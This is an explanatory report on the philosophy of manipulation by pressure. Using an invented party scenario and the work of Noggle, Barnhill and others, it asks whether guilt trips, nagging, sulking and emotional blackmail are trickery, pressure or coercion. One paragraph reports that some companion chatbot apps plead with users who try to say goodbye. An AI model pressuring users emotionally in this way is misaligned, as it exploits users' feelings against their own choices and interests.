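# Manipulation by Pressure: Guilt Trips, Nagging and Emotional Blackmail, and Whether They Are a Form of Trickery

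## What is manipulation by pressure, and why is it a puzzle?

Manipulating people is a way of influencing what they believe, feel or choose. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first English record of the word "manipulation" in this psychological sense to 1828. Philosophers published their first papers on what the word means in the 1970s, and few others appeared until the 2000s.

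The standard example of a manipulator in this literature is Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. He uses hints, leading remarks and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his faithful wife, Desdemona, has betrayed him, and Othello murders her. The scheme would fail if Othello understood what Iago was doing.

People also use the word "manipulation" for conduct that hides nothing. A teenager asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in. A man goes cold on his friend until the friend does what he wants. Everyone involved knows what is going on, and nobody need have said anything false. In these cases of manipulation by pressure, the influencer gets his way, or seems to, by making refusal unpleasant. They do not obviously have much in common with Iago's plot.

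### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually begin by placing manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion is giving someone reasons and leaving her to weigh them. Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by a threat so serious that it would be unreasonable to expect her to resist. A thief who demands "your money or your life" coerces, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), extends the term to an employer who threatens to fire anyone who will not work on Saturdays. Manipulation is a kind of influence on a person's choice that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and it is usually open to moral criticism.

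That description is too broad to be a definition, because it also covers a good deal of innocent influence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like day to day, so it hardly works as a reason, yet it would be odd to accuse the candidate of manipulation. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking are not obviously manipulative either, even when the viewer learns nothing new from them.

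Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of distinguishing manipulation from similar kinds of influence the "demarcation problem". They add that "influence that is not coercive" is a weak starting point, since philosophers do not understand coercion and persuasion very well either.

The wording of a remark also doesn't settle which kind of influence it is. Cohen imagines one partner telling the other, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" This could be reasoning, in the form of a fair reminder of the decision's consequences. It could also be pressure or outright intimidation. Which one it is depends on the relationship, including how serious each partner takes the other to be, what each intends, and how vulnerable the listener is. Most of the tactics that raise the puzzle depend on context in this way, so short examples of them need some background.

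### Two questions

Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that people often confuse. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, where it is wrong, why. Answering one limits the possible answers to the other. For example, if manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only decent way to influence anybody, which few people would accept.

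Sunstein defines manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. On his view, a doctor who manipulates a patient to spare her a serious health risk is still manipulating, but may be acting well. Jongepier and Klenk report a similar case from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which one might well applaud a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security.

Other philosophers take "manipulative" to be more like "cruel", so that calling something manipulative already condemns it. Wood objects that people explain what is bad about a practice by pointing out that it is manipulative, and this would explain much less than it seems to if "manipulative" already meant "bad".

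Nagging and sulking may be manipulation even though they are mostly petty. How much harm a tactic does bears on the evaluation question, which is separate from whether it is manipulation.

### Ten tactics and a party

Noggle opens his entry with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. Irving has tried giving her reasons without success, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten other tactics Irving might try, six of which work mainly by changing how Tonya sees the situation. Irving might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or stir up an emotion that makes his option seem more appropriate than it is. He might make her feel bad about herself and present his option as the cure ("negging"), make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his ("gaslighting"), or focus her attention on something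 she fears and heighten the fear.

The remaining four are the guilt trip, peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail, in which he includes sulking. Noggle does not insist that every item is manipulation. He allows that some cases will depend on details, and that a well-supported theory might lead people to revise their judgements.

An example made up for this report makes the differences easier to see. Ana has been at a party for three hours. It is eleven o'clock, she has work in the morning, and she wants to go home. Her friend Ben wants her to stay because he knows hardly anyone else there. She never promised to stay, he has his own way home, and nothing bad will happen to him if she leaves.

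Ben could use rational persuasion by reminding Ana that the band she came to hear goes on in ten minutes. He could also coerce her by force, locking the front door and pocketing the key. The other things he might do are harder to classify.

In a *guilt trip*, the influencer tries to make someone feel guilty for preferring what she prefers. Ben says, "I gave up a whole weekend to help you move, and you can't give me one evening?" He did help her move, but as a favour that didn't oblige her to give him an evening in return. Sunstein has a similar test case, in which a father presses his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising him and the possibility that he may not live much longer. Everything the father mentions may be true.

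If Ana had promised Ben a lift home, a reproach from him might be fair. Noggle makes the same allowance when someone wants to do something seriously immoral and guilt about it is appropriate.

*Nagging* is repeating a request that the other person has already refused, without adding any new reason. Ben asks Ana to stay, and she says no. He asks again while she looks for her coat, while she says goodbye to the host, and at the door, until she gives in because staying is less tiresome than being asked.

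In *peer pressure*, the unpleasant consequences of refusing come from the group. In Noggle's version, the manipulator convinces someone that her choice will bring disapproval, scorn or even rejection from her friends. Suppose Ben calls across the room that Ana is leaving already, and people groan. He tells her, without exaggerating, that they will tease her about it for weeks. If he did exaggerate, he would be misleading her as well as pressing her, and real cases often mix the two.

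In *sulking*, the influencer displays hurt or bad temper to get his way, usually without stating terms. For example, Ben says "Fine", turns away, and answers Ana's next three remarks with one word each. She can see that he is upset, and why. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, includes a sulker of this kind among eight sample cases, and specifies that the friend who gives in already knew the sulker was upset, so he learned nothing new from the sulking.

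*Emotional blackmail.* The influencer makes clear that they will withdraw affection, sulk or become hostile if the other person refuses. This is close to sulking, and Noggle lists the two as a single item. In sulking the unpleasantness has already begun, whereas in emotional blackmail it depends on what the other person does next. Ben says, "If you go now, don't bother calling me next week." He means it, and Ana knows that he does.

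*The lie.* Ben tells Ana that their old friend Marta will arrive within half an hour. Ben knows that Marta is in another city. Ana has not seen Marta in a year, so she stays.

### The puzzle

Most people would say that Ben manipulates Ana when he lies to her about Marta, and many would say the same of his nagging, sulking and blackmail. Yet the lie seems quite different. When Ben lies, Ana stays because she has the facts wrong, and she would leave if someone corrected her. When he nags her, she has no facts wrong that anyone could correct. She can know that he is repeating himself to wear her down and still stay.

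Secrecy may be what the two share. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits Iago and the lie about Marta. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are rather hard *not* to notice. Defenders could reply that only the manipulator's aim stays hidden, but a nagging teenager's aim is plain. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intentions, though it is hard to see why Ben's nagging should have to meet even that condition to count as manipulation.

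Jongepier and Klenk mention another way out, which is to classify overt guilt trips and pressure tactics as coercion, so that they are not counterexamples to a theory of manipulation. But on the usual understanding, someone is coerced only if it would be unreasonable to expect her to resist, and Ana could resist Ben's nagging by putting up with two more minutes of it. In other cases it is harder to say where such pressure ends and coercion begins, and some philosophers place both on a single scale. These tactics also seem to work when they are used openly. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who observes that a person can be fully aware that someone is manipulating her into feeling guilty, and still feel the guilt and act on it.

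Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes two main accounts of manipulation, one based on trickery and the other on non-coercive pressure. Each account fits some clear cases of manipulation but misses others. Trickery and pressure seem distinct, so it is puzzling that both should be forms of the same thing.

Guilt trips are harder to classify because they can look like either trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts them as trickery because they induce inappropriate or excessive guilt, whereas nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail do not seem to trick anyone. But to Ana, Ben's remark about the weekend may feel much like the sulking, as something unpleasant that will stop if she stays.

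Philosophers have proposed, or could propose, several answers:

- All manipulation is trickery, so that even Ben's nagging and sulking must put something wrong in Ana's mind.
- All manipulation is pressure, so that even the lie about Marta must push Ana in some way.
- Some further feature lies behind both trickery and pressure and makes each of them manipulation.
- Manipulation comes in two kinds, and no single feature defines them both.
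- Manipulation is a loose family of influences that resemble one another to varying degrees, with no strict definition to be had.

The choice matters a good deal, including for the evaluation question. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if no one feature is present in every case of manipulation, then no single moral reason can count against every case. The reason Ben's lie is wrong might then not apply to his nagging, and anyone who objects to the nagging would have to explain separately what is wrong with it.

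In 2025, Noggle and Cohen published rival books on manipulation within months of each other. Noggle looks for a common feature, a mistake that every manipulator tries to induce, while Cohen defends the view that manipulation is a loose family without one. De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between them in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. The editors planned the exchange for September 2026 and an issue of comments by four other philosophers for March 2027.

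Chatbots have made the question practical. Companies sell companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend, partner or confidant, and some of these apps plead with users who try to say goodbye. A regulator or designer who looks only for false statements would catch a chatbot that lied as Ben did about Marta, but could miss one that behaved as he did at the door with the coat. There may also be no person choosing the tactics. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out variations on a platform and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

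## Can guilt trips, sulking and nagging be explained as trickery?

If nagging and sulking caused an error in the target's mind, they would be the same sort of thing as the lie about Marta, and there would be no puzzle. Robert Noggle proposed a theory of this kind in 1996. It is the best-known version of the *trickery account*, which holds that manipulating someone means trying to induce a faulty mental state in her. A faulty mental state is a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard proper to it, as a belief does when it is false. Trickery in this sense does not require lying. Noggle has since changed his mind about pressure, but later writers still tend to start from the 1996 theory, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it the most significant effort to clarify the subject.

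### Three levers

Noggle begins with the idea that a manipulator treats a person as a machine and pulls its levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and the manipulator tries to move it away from that setting.

Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend only to beliefs that bear on it. The lie about Marta violates the first standard. Someone can also manipulate while stating only facts, by raising a red herring or by burying the one fact that matters under many others. Both violate the second standard.

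A person's desires ought to follow her own view of what she has most reason to do. Conditioning can produce desires that conflict with that view. In one story, the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway. Temptation is a more common source of such desires. A tempted person knows what would be best but wants something else more. Acting on that stronger desire is *akrasia*, or weakness of will, which Noggle later made the centre of his explanation of pressure.

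Emotions ought to fit the facts, in kind as well as in strength. Noggle imagines that Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who wants Peter to dislike Mary, tries to make him angry with her instead. Emotions also ought to draw attention to what matters, an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Fear, for example, makes people notice an approaching tornado. An emotion that fixes someone's attention on something unimportant to her choice is faulty even if she has the facts right.

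Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, or fall further short than they already do. Reasonable people disagree about how guilty or angry somebody ought to be, so Noggle uses the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the target. Lying works the same way, since someone who says what he believes is false has lied even if it happens to be true. Noggle also thinks there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they cannot tell when they are doing it, and people can usually tell what they believe. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that defends and extends Noggle's theory, adds the example of scholars who taught their apprentices that health depends on the balance of four humours. They passed on false beliefs in good faith, and it would be odd to call them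 manipulators.

On this definition, the method alone doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative. Someone who describes a famine vividly to make a friend feel as sad as he thinks the suffering deserves is trying to influence her feelings, but he isn't manipulating her. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". A racist who stirs up fears that he sincerely shares isn't manipulating anyone either, though Noggle says he may be doing something worse.

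### Bad reasons, and the target's own interests

Claudia Mills had published a similar definition in 1995, on which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Noggle finds the two theories nearly parallel where beliefs are concerned. They differ when the manipulator works on desires or feelings without offering any reasons. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, gives the example of sellers who bake cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers keener. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, although the sellers have not disguised a bad reason as a good one. Dunstan objects that someone can also manipulate by giving only good reasons. Two colleagues are candidates for the same promotion, and only one of them knows it. He talks the other man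 into resigning by truthfully mentioning the long commute and the poor management. Noggle can explain this as a deliberate omission of something relevant, which Mills's wording does not obviously cover.

Barnhill thinks Noggle is almost right but that his definition is too broad. It would cover slipping someone a drug to make her agreeable, as well as simple lying and intimidation, none of which she regards as manipulation. She adds a clause explicitly excluding lying and intimidation, which she admits readers may find ad hoc.

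Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. In an invented example, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that tough-looking policies will get him re-elected, and Bush, who is thinking too much about his own career, adopts them. Bush falls well short of the ideals for motive and feeling, and we can suppose that Rove knows it, but to Barnhill this looks like ordinary advice. The target of a guilt trip makes the opposite error and gives her own interests too little weight. Barnhill therefore defines manipulation as intentionally and directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the manipulator's ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in it on this occasion. Barnhill includes "typically" because manipulation can benefit its target. She thinks a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine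 is manipulating him, even though he is better off for it.

### The tactics as trickery

Guilt trips fit the trickery account best. In Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike thinks she ought to save her money. He spends a whole weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to such a dangerous country. She feels very guilty and cancels. If Mike thinks that much guilt is unwarranted, he is manipulating her under Noggle's definition. Ben's remark about the weekend he spent helping Ana move is also manipulative by that definition, provided he knows that she owes him nothing for it.

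In Noggle's example of sulking, Hansel and Gretel are a couple who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants, and the sulking need not change any of her beliefs. According to Noggle, Hansel is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves on a night when hers should count for more. Noggle explains another case in much the same way. Jill is afraid that her employer will lay people off. Jack reminds her of this while they are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays, because she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. She may be right to worry about her job, but that has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

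Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are trickery whenever the person applying the pressure exaggerates the consequences of refusing. Ben might tell Ana that everyone will be furious if she refuses, though he expects only a few jokes, or that he will never speak to her again, though he intends to keep talking to her.

Nagging involves no such obvious error. The most likely candidate is a fault of attention. By the fifth time Ben asks Ana to stay, she may be thinking more about his wish than about her need for sleep.

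### The same tactics without the errors

All of these explanations rely on the target making some mistake. If that mistake is what makes a tactic manipulative, the tactic should no longer seem manipulative without it.

Guilt roughly fits this pattern. Suppose Ana did promise to stay until midnight, and forgot. Ben reminds her, she feels guilty, and she hangs her coat back up. Her guilt is not mistaken, and it is hard to see any manipulation in what Ben did. Barnhill pairs the holiday story with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her company. Mike tells her all weekend that this was wrong and that she should give the money back, until she feels so guilty that she does. Mike is as persistent as before and Janice feels just as bad, but Barnhill thinks her guilt is appropriate and so does not count this as manipulation. Trickery theorists can explain the difference between the two weekends,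 unlike someone who thinks manipulation is simply making people uncomfortable.

Someone can manipulate another person even through guilt that is deserved. Suppose Ana forgot Ben's birthday last month and has good reason to feel bad about it, and Ben brings it up as she is leaving. Her guilt fits the forgotten birthday but has little to do with whether she should go home at eleven, unless staying would be a fair way to make up for it. If Ben knows this, Noggle can treat his case like Jack's, because Ben has used fitting guilt to turn Ana's attention to the wrong thing.

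Ben could also keep bringing up the broken promise after Ana has apologised and explained why she must go. If he means each reproach to make her feel guiltier than she should, the trickery account still applies. But she may feel no guiltier the fifth time than the first, and stay only because she is sick of hearing about it. In that case Ben has been nagging her, and her guilt doesn't explain why she stays.

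Noggle's theory judges influence by the influencer's own ideals, which causes a different difficulty here. On this theory, a father who honestly believes that his grown-up daughter owes him a weekly visit does not manipulate her, however unreasonable he is and however guilty she feels. Noggle accepts the parallel result for sulking. Many children who sulk, and some adults, really think that their wishes matter more than other people's. They may be selfish, but he says that accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying when she says what she honestly believes.

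Dunstan thinks this lets off too many people. In his version of the dinner, Hansel sulks without any plan, and when a friend points out that he was playing on Gretel's sympathy, he agrees and apologises. For Dunstan, it is enough that Hansel meant to influence her and would have believed, had he thought about it at the time, that his sulking would lead her astray. This covers the thoughtless sulker, but not one who thinks it over carefully and concludes that everyone should have let him choose.

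Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, based on whether the guilt really is excessive. This would count the unreasonable father as manipulative, but also the honest teachers of the four humours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

Sulking is harder to explain as trickery than guilt trips are. Suppose Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. Gretel feels no sympathy for him. She thinks he is being childish and that it is her turn to choose. But she knows he will sulk all through dinner, and she would rather eat Chinese food in peace than Lebanese food opposite a man who won't speak to her, so she gives in. She has given his preference exactly the weight it deserves, and changed her mind because she is right that refusing would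 make dinner unpleasant.

A trickery theorist might reply that Gretel is still giving too much weight to the sulk. But she is the one who would have to sit through it, and if she minds that much, it is surely relevant to where she should eat. The theorist might add that the sulk should not count, because Hansel was wrong to sulk. That is a reasonable complaint about Hansel, but it does not identify any fault in Gretel's beliefs, feelings or attention, and on the trickery account he manipulates her only if he is trying to cause such a fault.

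A natural reply for defenders of the trickery view is that peer pressure and emotional blackmail work by causing excessive fear. Suppose Ana knows that her friends really will tease her for weeks and that Ben really will refuse her calls. Many people, especially adolescents, dread disapproval far more than it merits. If Ben is counting on Ana to be more frightened than the teasing warrants, he is trying to induce an unfitting emotion, even though he has told her nothing untrue. This reply probably covers a large share of real cases, but not all of them. Ben may expect Ana to be exactly as worried as she should be, since a friendship can be worth an hour at a party and it is reasonable to fear losing it.

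Barnhill can make little use of this reply. In one of her examples, a man and a woman grab the same ten-dollar coat at a clearance sale. He glares at her and tells her to let go or she'll be sorry. She doesn't believe he will hurt her, but she is frightened and lets go. Her fear is excessive and he meant to cause it, yet Barnhill classifies this as intimidation, which she excludes from manipulation. Barnhill's clause about self-interest raises another problem. Ben's accurate warning concerns Ana's own standing with her friends, so it is closer to Rove's advice about re-election than to a guilt trip.

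Dunstan explains peer pressure as temptation. In his example, Sarah is trying to cut down on alcohol, and her friend Percy buys her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she tries to refuse. Dunstan argues that Percy is inflaming Sarah's desire to drink when he knows that her best reasons are against it. This is plausible for Sarah, who wants the drink, but Ana has no secret desire to stay at the party for Ben to inflame. Earlier in the thesis, Dunstan uses the same example to illustrate pressure, and says that Percy's displeasure makes refusing less attractive but not unacceptable. That description also fits Ana, and it doesn't require her to make any mistake.

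Nagging is the clearest case against the trickery view, because it involves so little error. The view's best suggestion was that nagging makes its target give a request more attention than it deserves. But if someone pointed this out to Ana, she could agree and still be bothered by Ben's asking until he stopped. The suggestion is more plausible where nagging makes someone forget her reasons for refusing, for instance if Ana forgot that she had work in the morning because Ben would not let her think. That may happen often, but nagging can succeed without it.

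The encyclopedia entry mentions another possibility, from Michael Cholbi. He draws on ego depletion, the disputed psychological idea that self-control runs down with use. A target whose resistance to temptation has worn out may form an intention that does not reflect her considered values, and a trickery theorist could add faulty intentions to the list of faulty mental states. This fits a person who says yes out of exhaustion and regrets it at once, but not a rested, clear-headed person who works out that saying yes is the easiest way to get some quiet.

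Dunstan gives an example of such a calculation. A child asks his father for a toy every day, and the father eventually buys it to make the child stop asking. On Dunstan's analysis, the child has changed the father's situation so that buying the toy is now the better choice. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view as holding that manipulators always bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. The father's rational capacities seem to be working normally. If the child is manipulating him, the dominant view is wrong, and so is the trickery account.

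### Denying that these cases are manipulation

A trickery theorist may answer that the child is not manipulating him. Noggle's 1996 paper offers support for this answer. It says that someone who gives sincere counsel can still be pushy, or can fail to respect the other person's right to reject it, but that these faults are different from manipulation. Ben, who honestly thinks that Ana would enjoy the band and tells her so eleven times, would then be pushy but not manipulative. In a footnote, Noggle also sets aside cases in which one person leaves another with very limited options. He prefers to call this "maneuvering" and compares it to herding sheep, whereas manipulation is like riding a horse. A herder works on the animal from outside by altering its surroundings. Hansel's sulk looks like herding if Gretel's sympathy plays no part.

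Barnhill makes a similar division, but she uses the word "manipulation" for both sides of it. In her example, a couple are discussing whether to take the family camping. The partner in favour asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other partner then agrees, so as not to disappoint them. Because agreeing has become the ideal response, Barnhill calls this manipulation of a situation rather than of a person. She says she has no unified account of the two, and asks readers to set the camping example aside.

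Dunstan also grants that pressure deserves the name "manipulation". He then compares it to making a library room uncomfortably hot so that other people will leave, and says he thinks of the "true" concept as influence that engages the target's beliefs, desires and emotions. The rest of the thesis covers only that kind of influence.

A trickery theorist can call a nagging child a nuisance rather than a manipulator without straying far from ordinary speech. That is harder to do with emotional blackmail, which is close to the standard example of a manipulative relationship, and people who complain of it are rarely complaining that the other person was bluffing. It would be strange if Ben manipulated Ana when he threatened to drop her without meaning it, but stopped manipulating her once he meant it. Barnhill and Dunstan both defend versions of the trickery account, yet both accept that the word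 "manipulation" properly applies to some cases that involve no error, which counts against the account as a complete theory.

### Hidden influence and hidden aims

Perhaps manipulation is a kind of trickery because the target doesn't know what the manipulator is doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Their view works well for the tricks of framing and misdirection that psychologists study. It also explains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they don't notice.

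The entry quotes a related formula from Alan Strudler, who describes influence that has its effect "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. Strudler says that such influence is manipulative, without claiming that all manipulation works this way, but his formula is still a useful test. The lie about Marta passes it, while nagging and sulking fail because they depend on Ana noticing them. A request she did not hear would put no pressure on her, and neither would a sulk she mistook for tiredness.

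Nagging can work even on someone who sees how it works. Ana can say to Ben, "You're just going to keep on until I give in," and then give in. People may well underestimate how far repetition wears them down, and in those cases part of the mechanism is hidden from them, but it doesn't have to be. Some tactics that a trickery theorist would readily count as trickery can also work in the open. In one of Dunstan's examples, Megan flirts with a shop assistant in front of her boyfriend, Darcy, and catches his eye and winks. He knows that she is only doing it to make him jealous, and he is jealous anyway. Noggle had already rejected definitions in terms of acting "behind the back" for this reason.

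In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), the philosopher Radim Bělohrad defends Noggle's theory but argues that manipulation also essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. On his view, a manipulator has to project an intention she does not have, as Iago constantly does when he plays the loyal friend. The view also fits sulking better than one might expect. A sulker seldom states terms, and if Ana asks Ben what is wrong, he can say "Nothing", as though he were merely upset and not trying to influence how she spends her evening. It fits guilt trips too, since Ben can claim he was only remembering the weekend of the move. Gregory Whitfield's weaker requirement of plausible deniability fits both tactics even better, because Ana may know exactly what Ben is doing and still be unable to prove it.

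Neither version explains open nagging, where the aim is as plain as the teenager's wish for a phone. They also fail to explain Ben's threat that Ana needn't bother calling if she leaves, which works because she understands exactly what he wants. He may be keeping quiet about why he wants her company, but he could tell her that he knows hardly anyone else there and carry on nagging as before.

Bělohrad comments on a case of open influence from a 1978 paper by Joel Rudinow. A man called Jones is leaving for a poker game, and his wife sets about seducing him so that he will stay at home. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him, and she cheerfully admits it. Rudinow and Barnhill both regard this as manipulation. Bělohrad answers that Mrs Jones can be so explicit because, in Rudinow's story, she is certain that her husband won't be able to resist.

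This answer doesn't help much with nagging. Ben has no such certainty, because Ana could resist him by walking to the bus stop, yet he is still open about what he wants.

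## How does manipulative pressure differ from coercion and from ordinary incentives?

When Ben nags Ana at the door, he makes leaving more unpleasant. On the *pressure account*, this is enough to make his nagging manipulative, though the unpleasantness is too mild for it to count as coercion. Ana need not be wrong about anything, so open nagging, which the trickery account cannot explain, becomes a standard case of manipulation. But robbers, employers, shopkeepers and strikers also make people's options more or less attractive, and most people would not call them manipulators for it.

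### A scale from persuasion to coercion

One of the earliest sustained discussions of manipulation comes from medical ethics, where it matters whether a patient has really agreed to a treatment. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) reports that writers in that field usually count all influence between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe an in-between case in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug he needs, and makes clear that she will be upset with him if he doesn't. He is not convinced that taking it is the best course, but she has intimidated him, and he agrees because that seems likely to keep them on better terms. Faden and her colleagues say he would find it "awkward and difficult" to refuse, but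 not overwhelmingly difficult, and they count this as manipulation. The patient may well be right that the doctor would be upset and that refusing would strain their relationship.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the scale in more detail, as a "spectrum of force" that runs from physical compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He puts the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion, so some manipulation may be a way of forcing people. He also places enticement beyond persuasion, which means that a tempting offer involves less force than an argument does. His scale therefore doesn't quite measure how much each method respects a person's reasoning.

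Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) add a condition about the influencer's intentions. They hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince the other person, in good faith, that the action fits her own rational assessment of the outcome. Instead, he tries to get her agreement by deliberately putting pressure on what he takes to be the "manipulable features" of her motivation. A doctor who lets her disappointment show while she argues for the drug isn't necessarily manipulating her patient, but she is if she notices that he can't bear to let people down, stops arguing, and uses this to get his agreement. The phrase "manipulable features" is vague, though. If it covers anything in a person that others can use to move her, then it includes her wish for money, and every employer who offers wages instead of arguments is a manipulator.

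Allen Wood (2014) distinguishes coercion from manipulation by their effect on a person's alternatives. On his definition, which Dunstan quotes, coercion leaves a person with "no acceptable alternative". Manipulation leaves the alternatives in place but makes them less attractive. Circumstances can also do either, so Wood concludes that there can be coercion without a coercer and manipulation without a manipulator. Gerald Harrison's review of the collection containing Wood's essay reports an objection from another contributor, Marcia Baron, that people more naturally speak of force when nobody does the coercing. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has an example that fits Wood's view better. In some faculty meetings, custom obliges everyone to announce their vote before the secret ballot. This makes dissent harder for most people, though perhaps nobody planned it and nothing about it is hidden.

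Baron discussed manipulation by pressure in a 2003 essay on manipulativeness as a vice. Most of these writers treat pressure as only one form of manipulation. According to Barnhill, for example, Faden and Beauchamp also recognise "psychological manipulation", which works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. They claim that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative, which leaves room for manipulation without pressure.

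### When a threat becomes coercion

"If you go now, don't bother calling me next week" is a threat, and people usually coerce by making threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion stipulates a narrow usage, shared by most theorists, that excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. That is a sensible limit for an encyclopedia entry, but it doesn't explain why Ben's threat differs from a robber's.

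Kligman and Culver use the usual test for coercion, whether it would be unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist. The test doesn't depend on whether Ana resists, since a timid person may give in to a threat that most people would ignore.

If the test simply compares how bad it would be to refuse with how bad it would be to comply, it has the strange result that the same threat can be coercion when the demand is small but only manipulation when the demand is serious. Losing a friend is usually worse than losing an hour's sleep, so a rational Ana would stay, and Ben would be coercing her. But if Ben made the same threat to get her to lie to the police for him, it would be reasonable to expect her to refuse, so if she gave in, he would only have manipulated her.

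In *Coercion*, Kiener considers a threat to break someone's window unless she kills another person. The threat may be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but it hardly excuses the killing. Some theorists conclude that no single concept of coercion serves every purpose. Alan Wertheimer takes the demand into account by holding that a threat coerces only if the victim is morally entitled to give in to it. A victim may be entitled to damage a car to save her arm, but not to kill someone to save her flowers.

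Wertheimer's condition doesn't explain why Ben isn't coercing Ana in the party example, because she is entitled to stay another hour. To explain that, a pressure theorist has to say that coercion also requires the threatened consequence to be serious in itself, however little Ben is asking for.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure seriousness. Feinberg measures it by how harmful the person considers the alternatives and how much psychological pressure she feels, whereas Serena Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs. Dunstan sides with the subjective view. A threat of a small scar might be unacceptable to a very vain person but matter much less to someone who already has scars. On Feinberg's measure, Ben might be coercing Ana if he were her only friend in a new city, and merely manipulating her if she had twenty others. Olsaretti's list might give the same result if it includes having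 at least one friend.

A threat can also mean more than it literally says. In another of Dunstan's examples, someone threatens to pour your tea down the drain unless you do as he says. Dunstan grants that many people would hardly call this a threat, but in some abusive relationships it could be enough to cause arguments, guilt and a sense of powerlessness. Similarly, if Ben were Ana's partner and she lived in his flat, she might reasonably take "don't bother calling" to mean that she was about to lose her home, and the case for calling it coercion would be much stronger.

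Some philosophers also ask whether the threatener had any right to carry out the threat. On what Kiener calls "moralised" views, an employer coerces an employee when he says "Sleep with me or I will fire you", but not when he says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". On non-moralised views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even if the threat is legitimate.

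A moralised view can still count Ben as a coercer, even though he has every right to stop being Ana's friend, because ordinary blackmail also threatens things that the blackmailer has a right to do. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report a woman's crimes to the police unless she joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but some defenders of the moralised view say that tying the report to an unrelated demand is wrong. Emotional blackmail has the same structure. People are nearly always free to withdraw their affection and hardly ever entitled to bargain with it, so the size of the threatened loss separates mild emotional blackmail from severe better than rights do.

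### Wages, strikes and honest sadness

The pressure account seems to count too many mild forms of pressure as manipulation. An employer offers Ana extra pay to work on Saturday. A shop cuts its prices until midnight. Nurses strike for a better contract, and a woman selling her house says she will take it off the market unless the buyer raises his offer. Ben tells Ana, truthfully, "I'll be sad if you go." They all point to an advantage or disadvantage of a choice, and most of them created it themselves.

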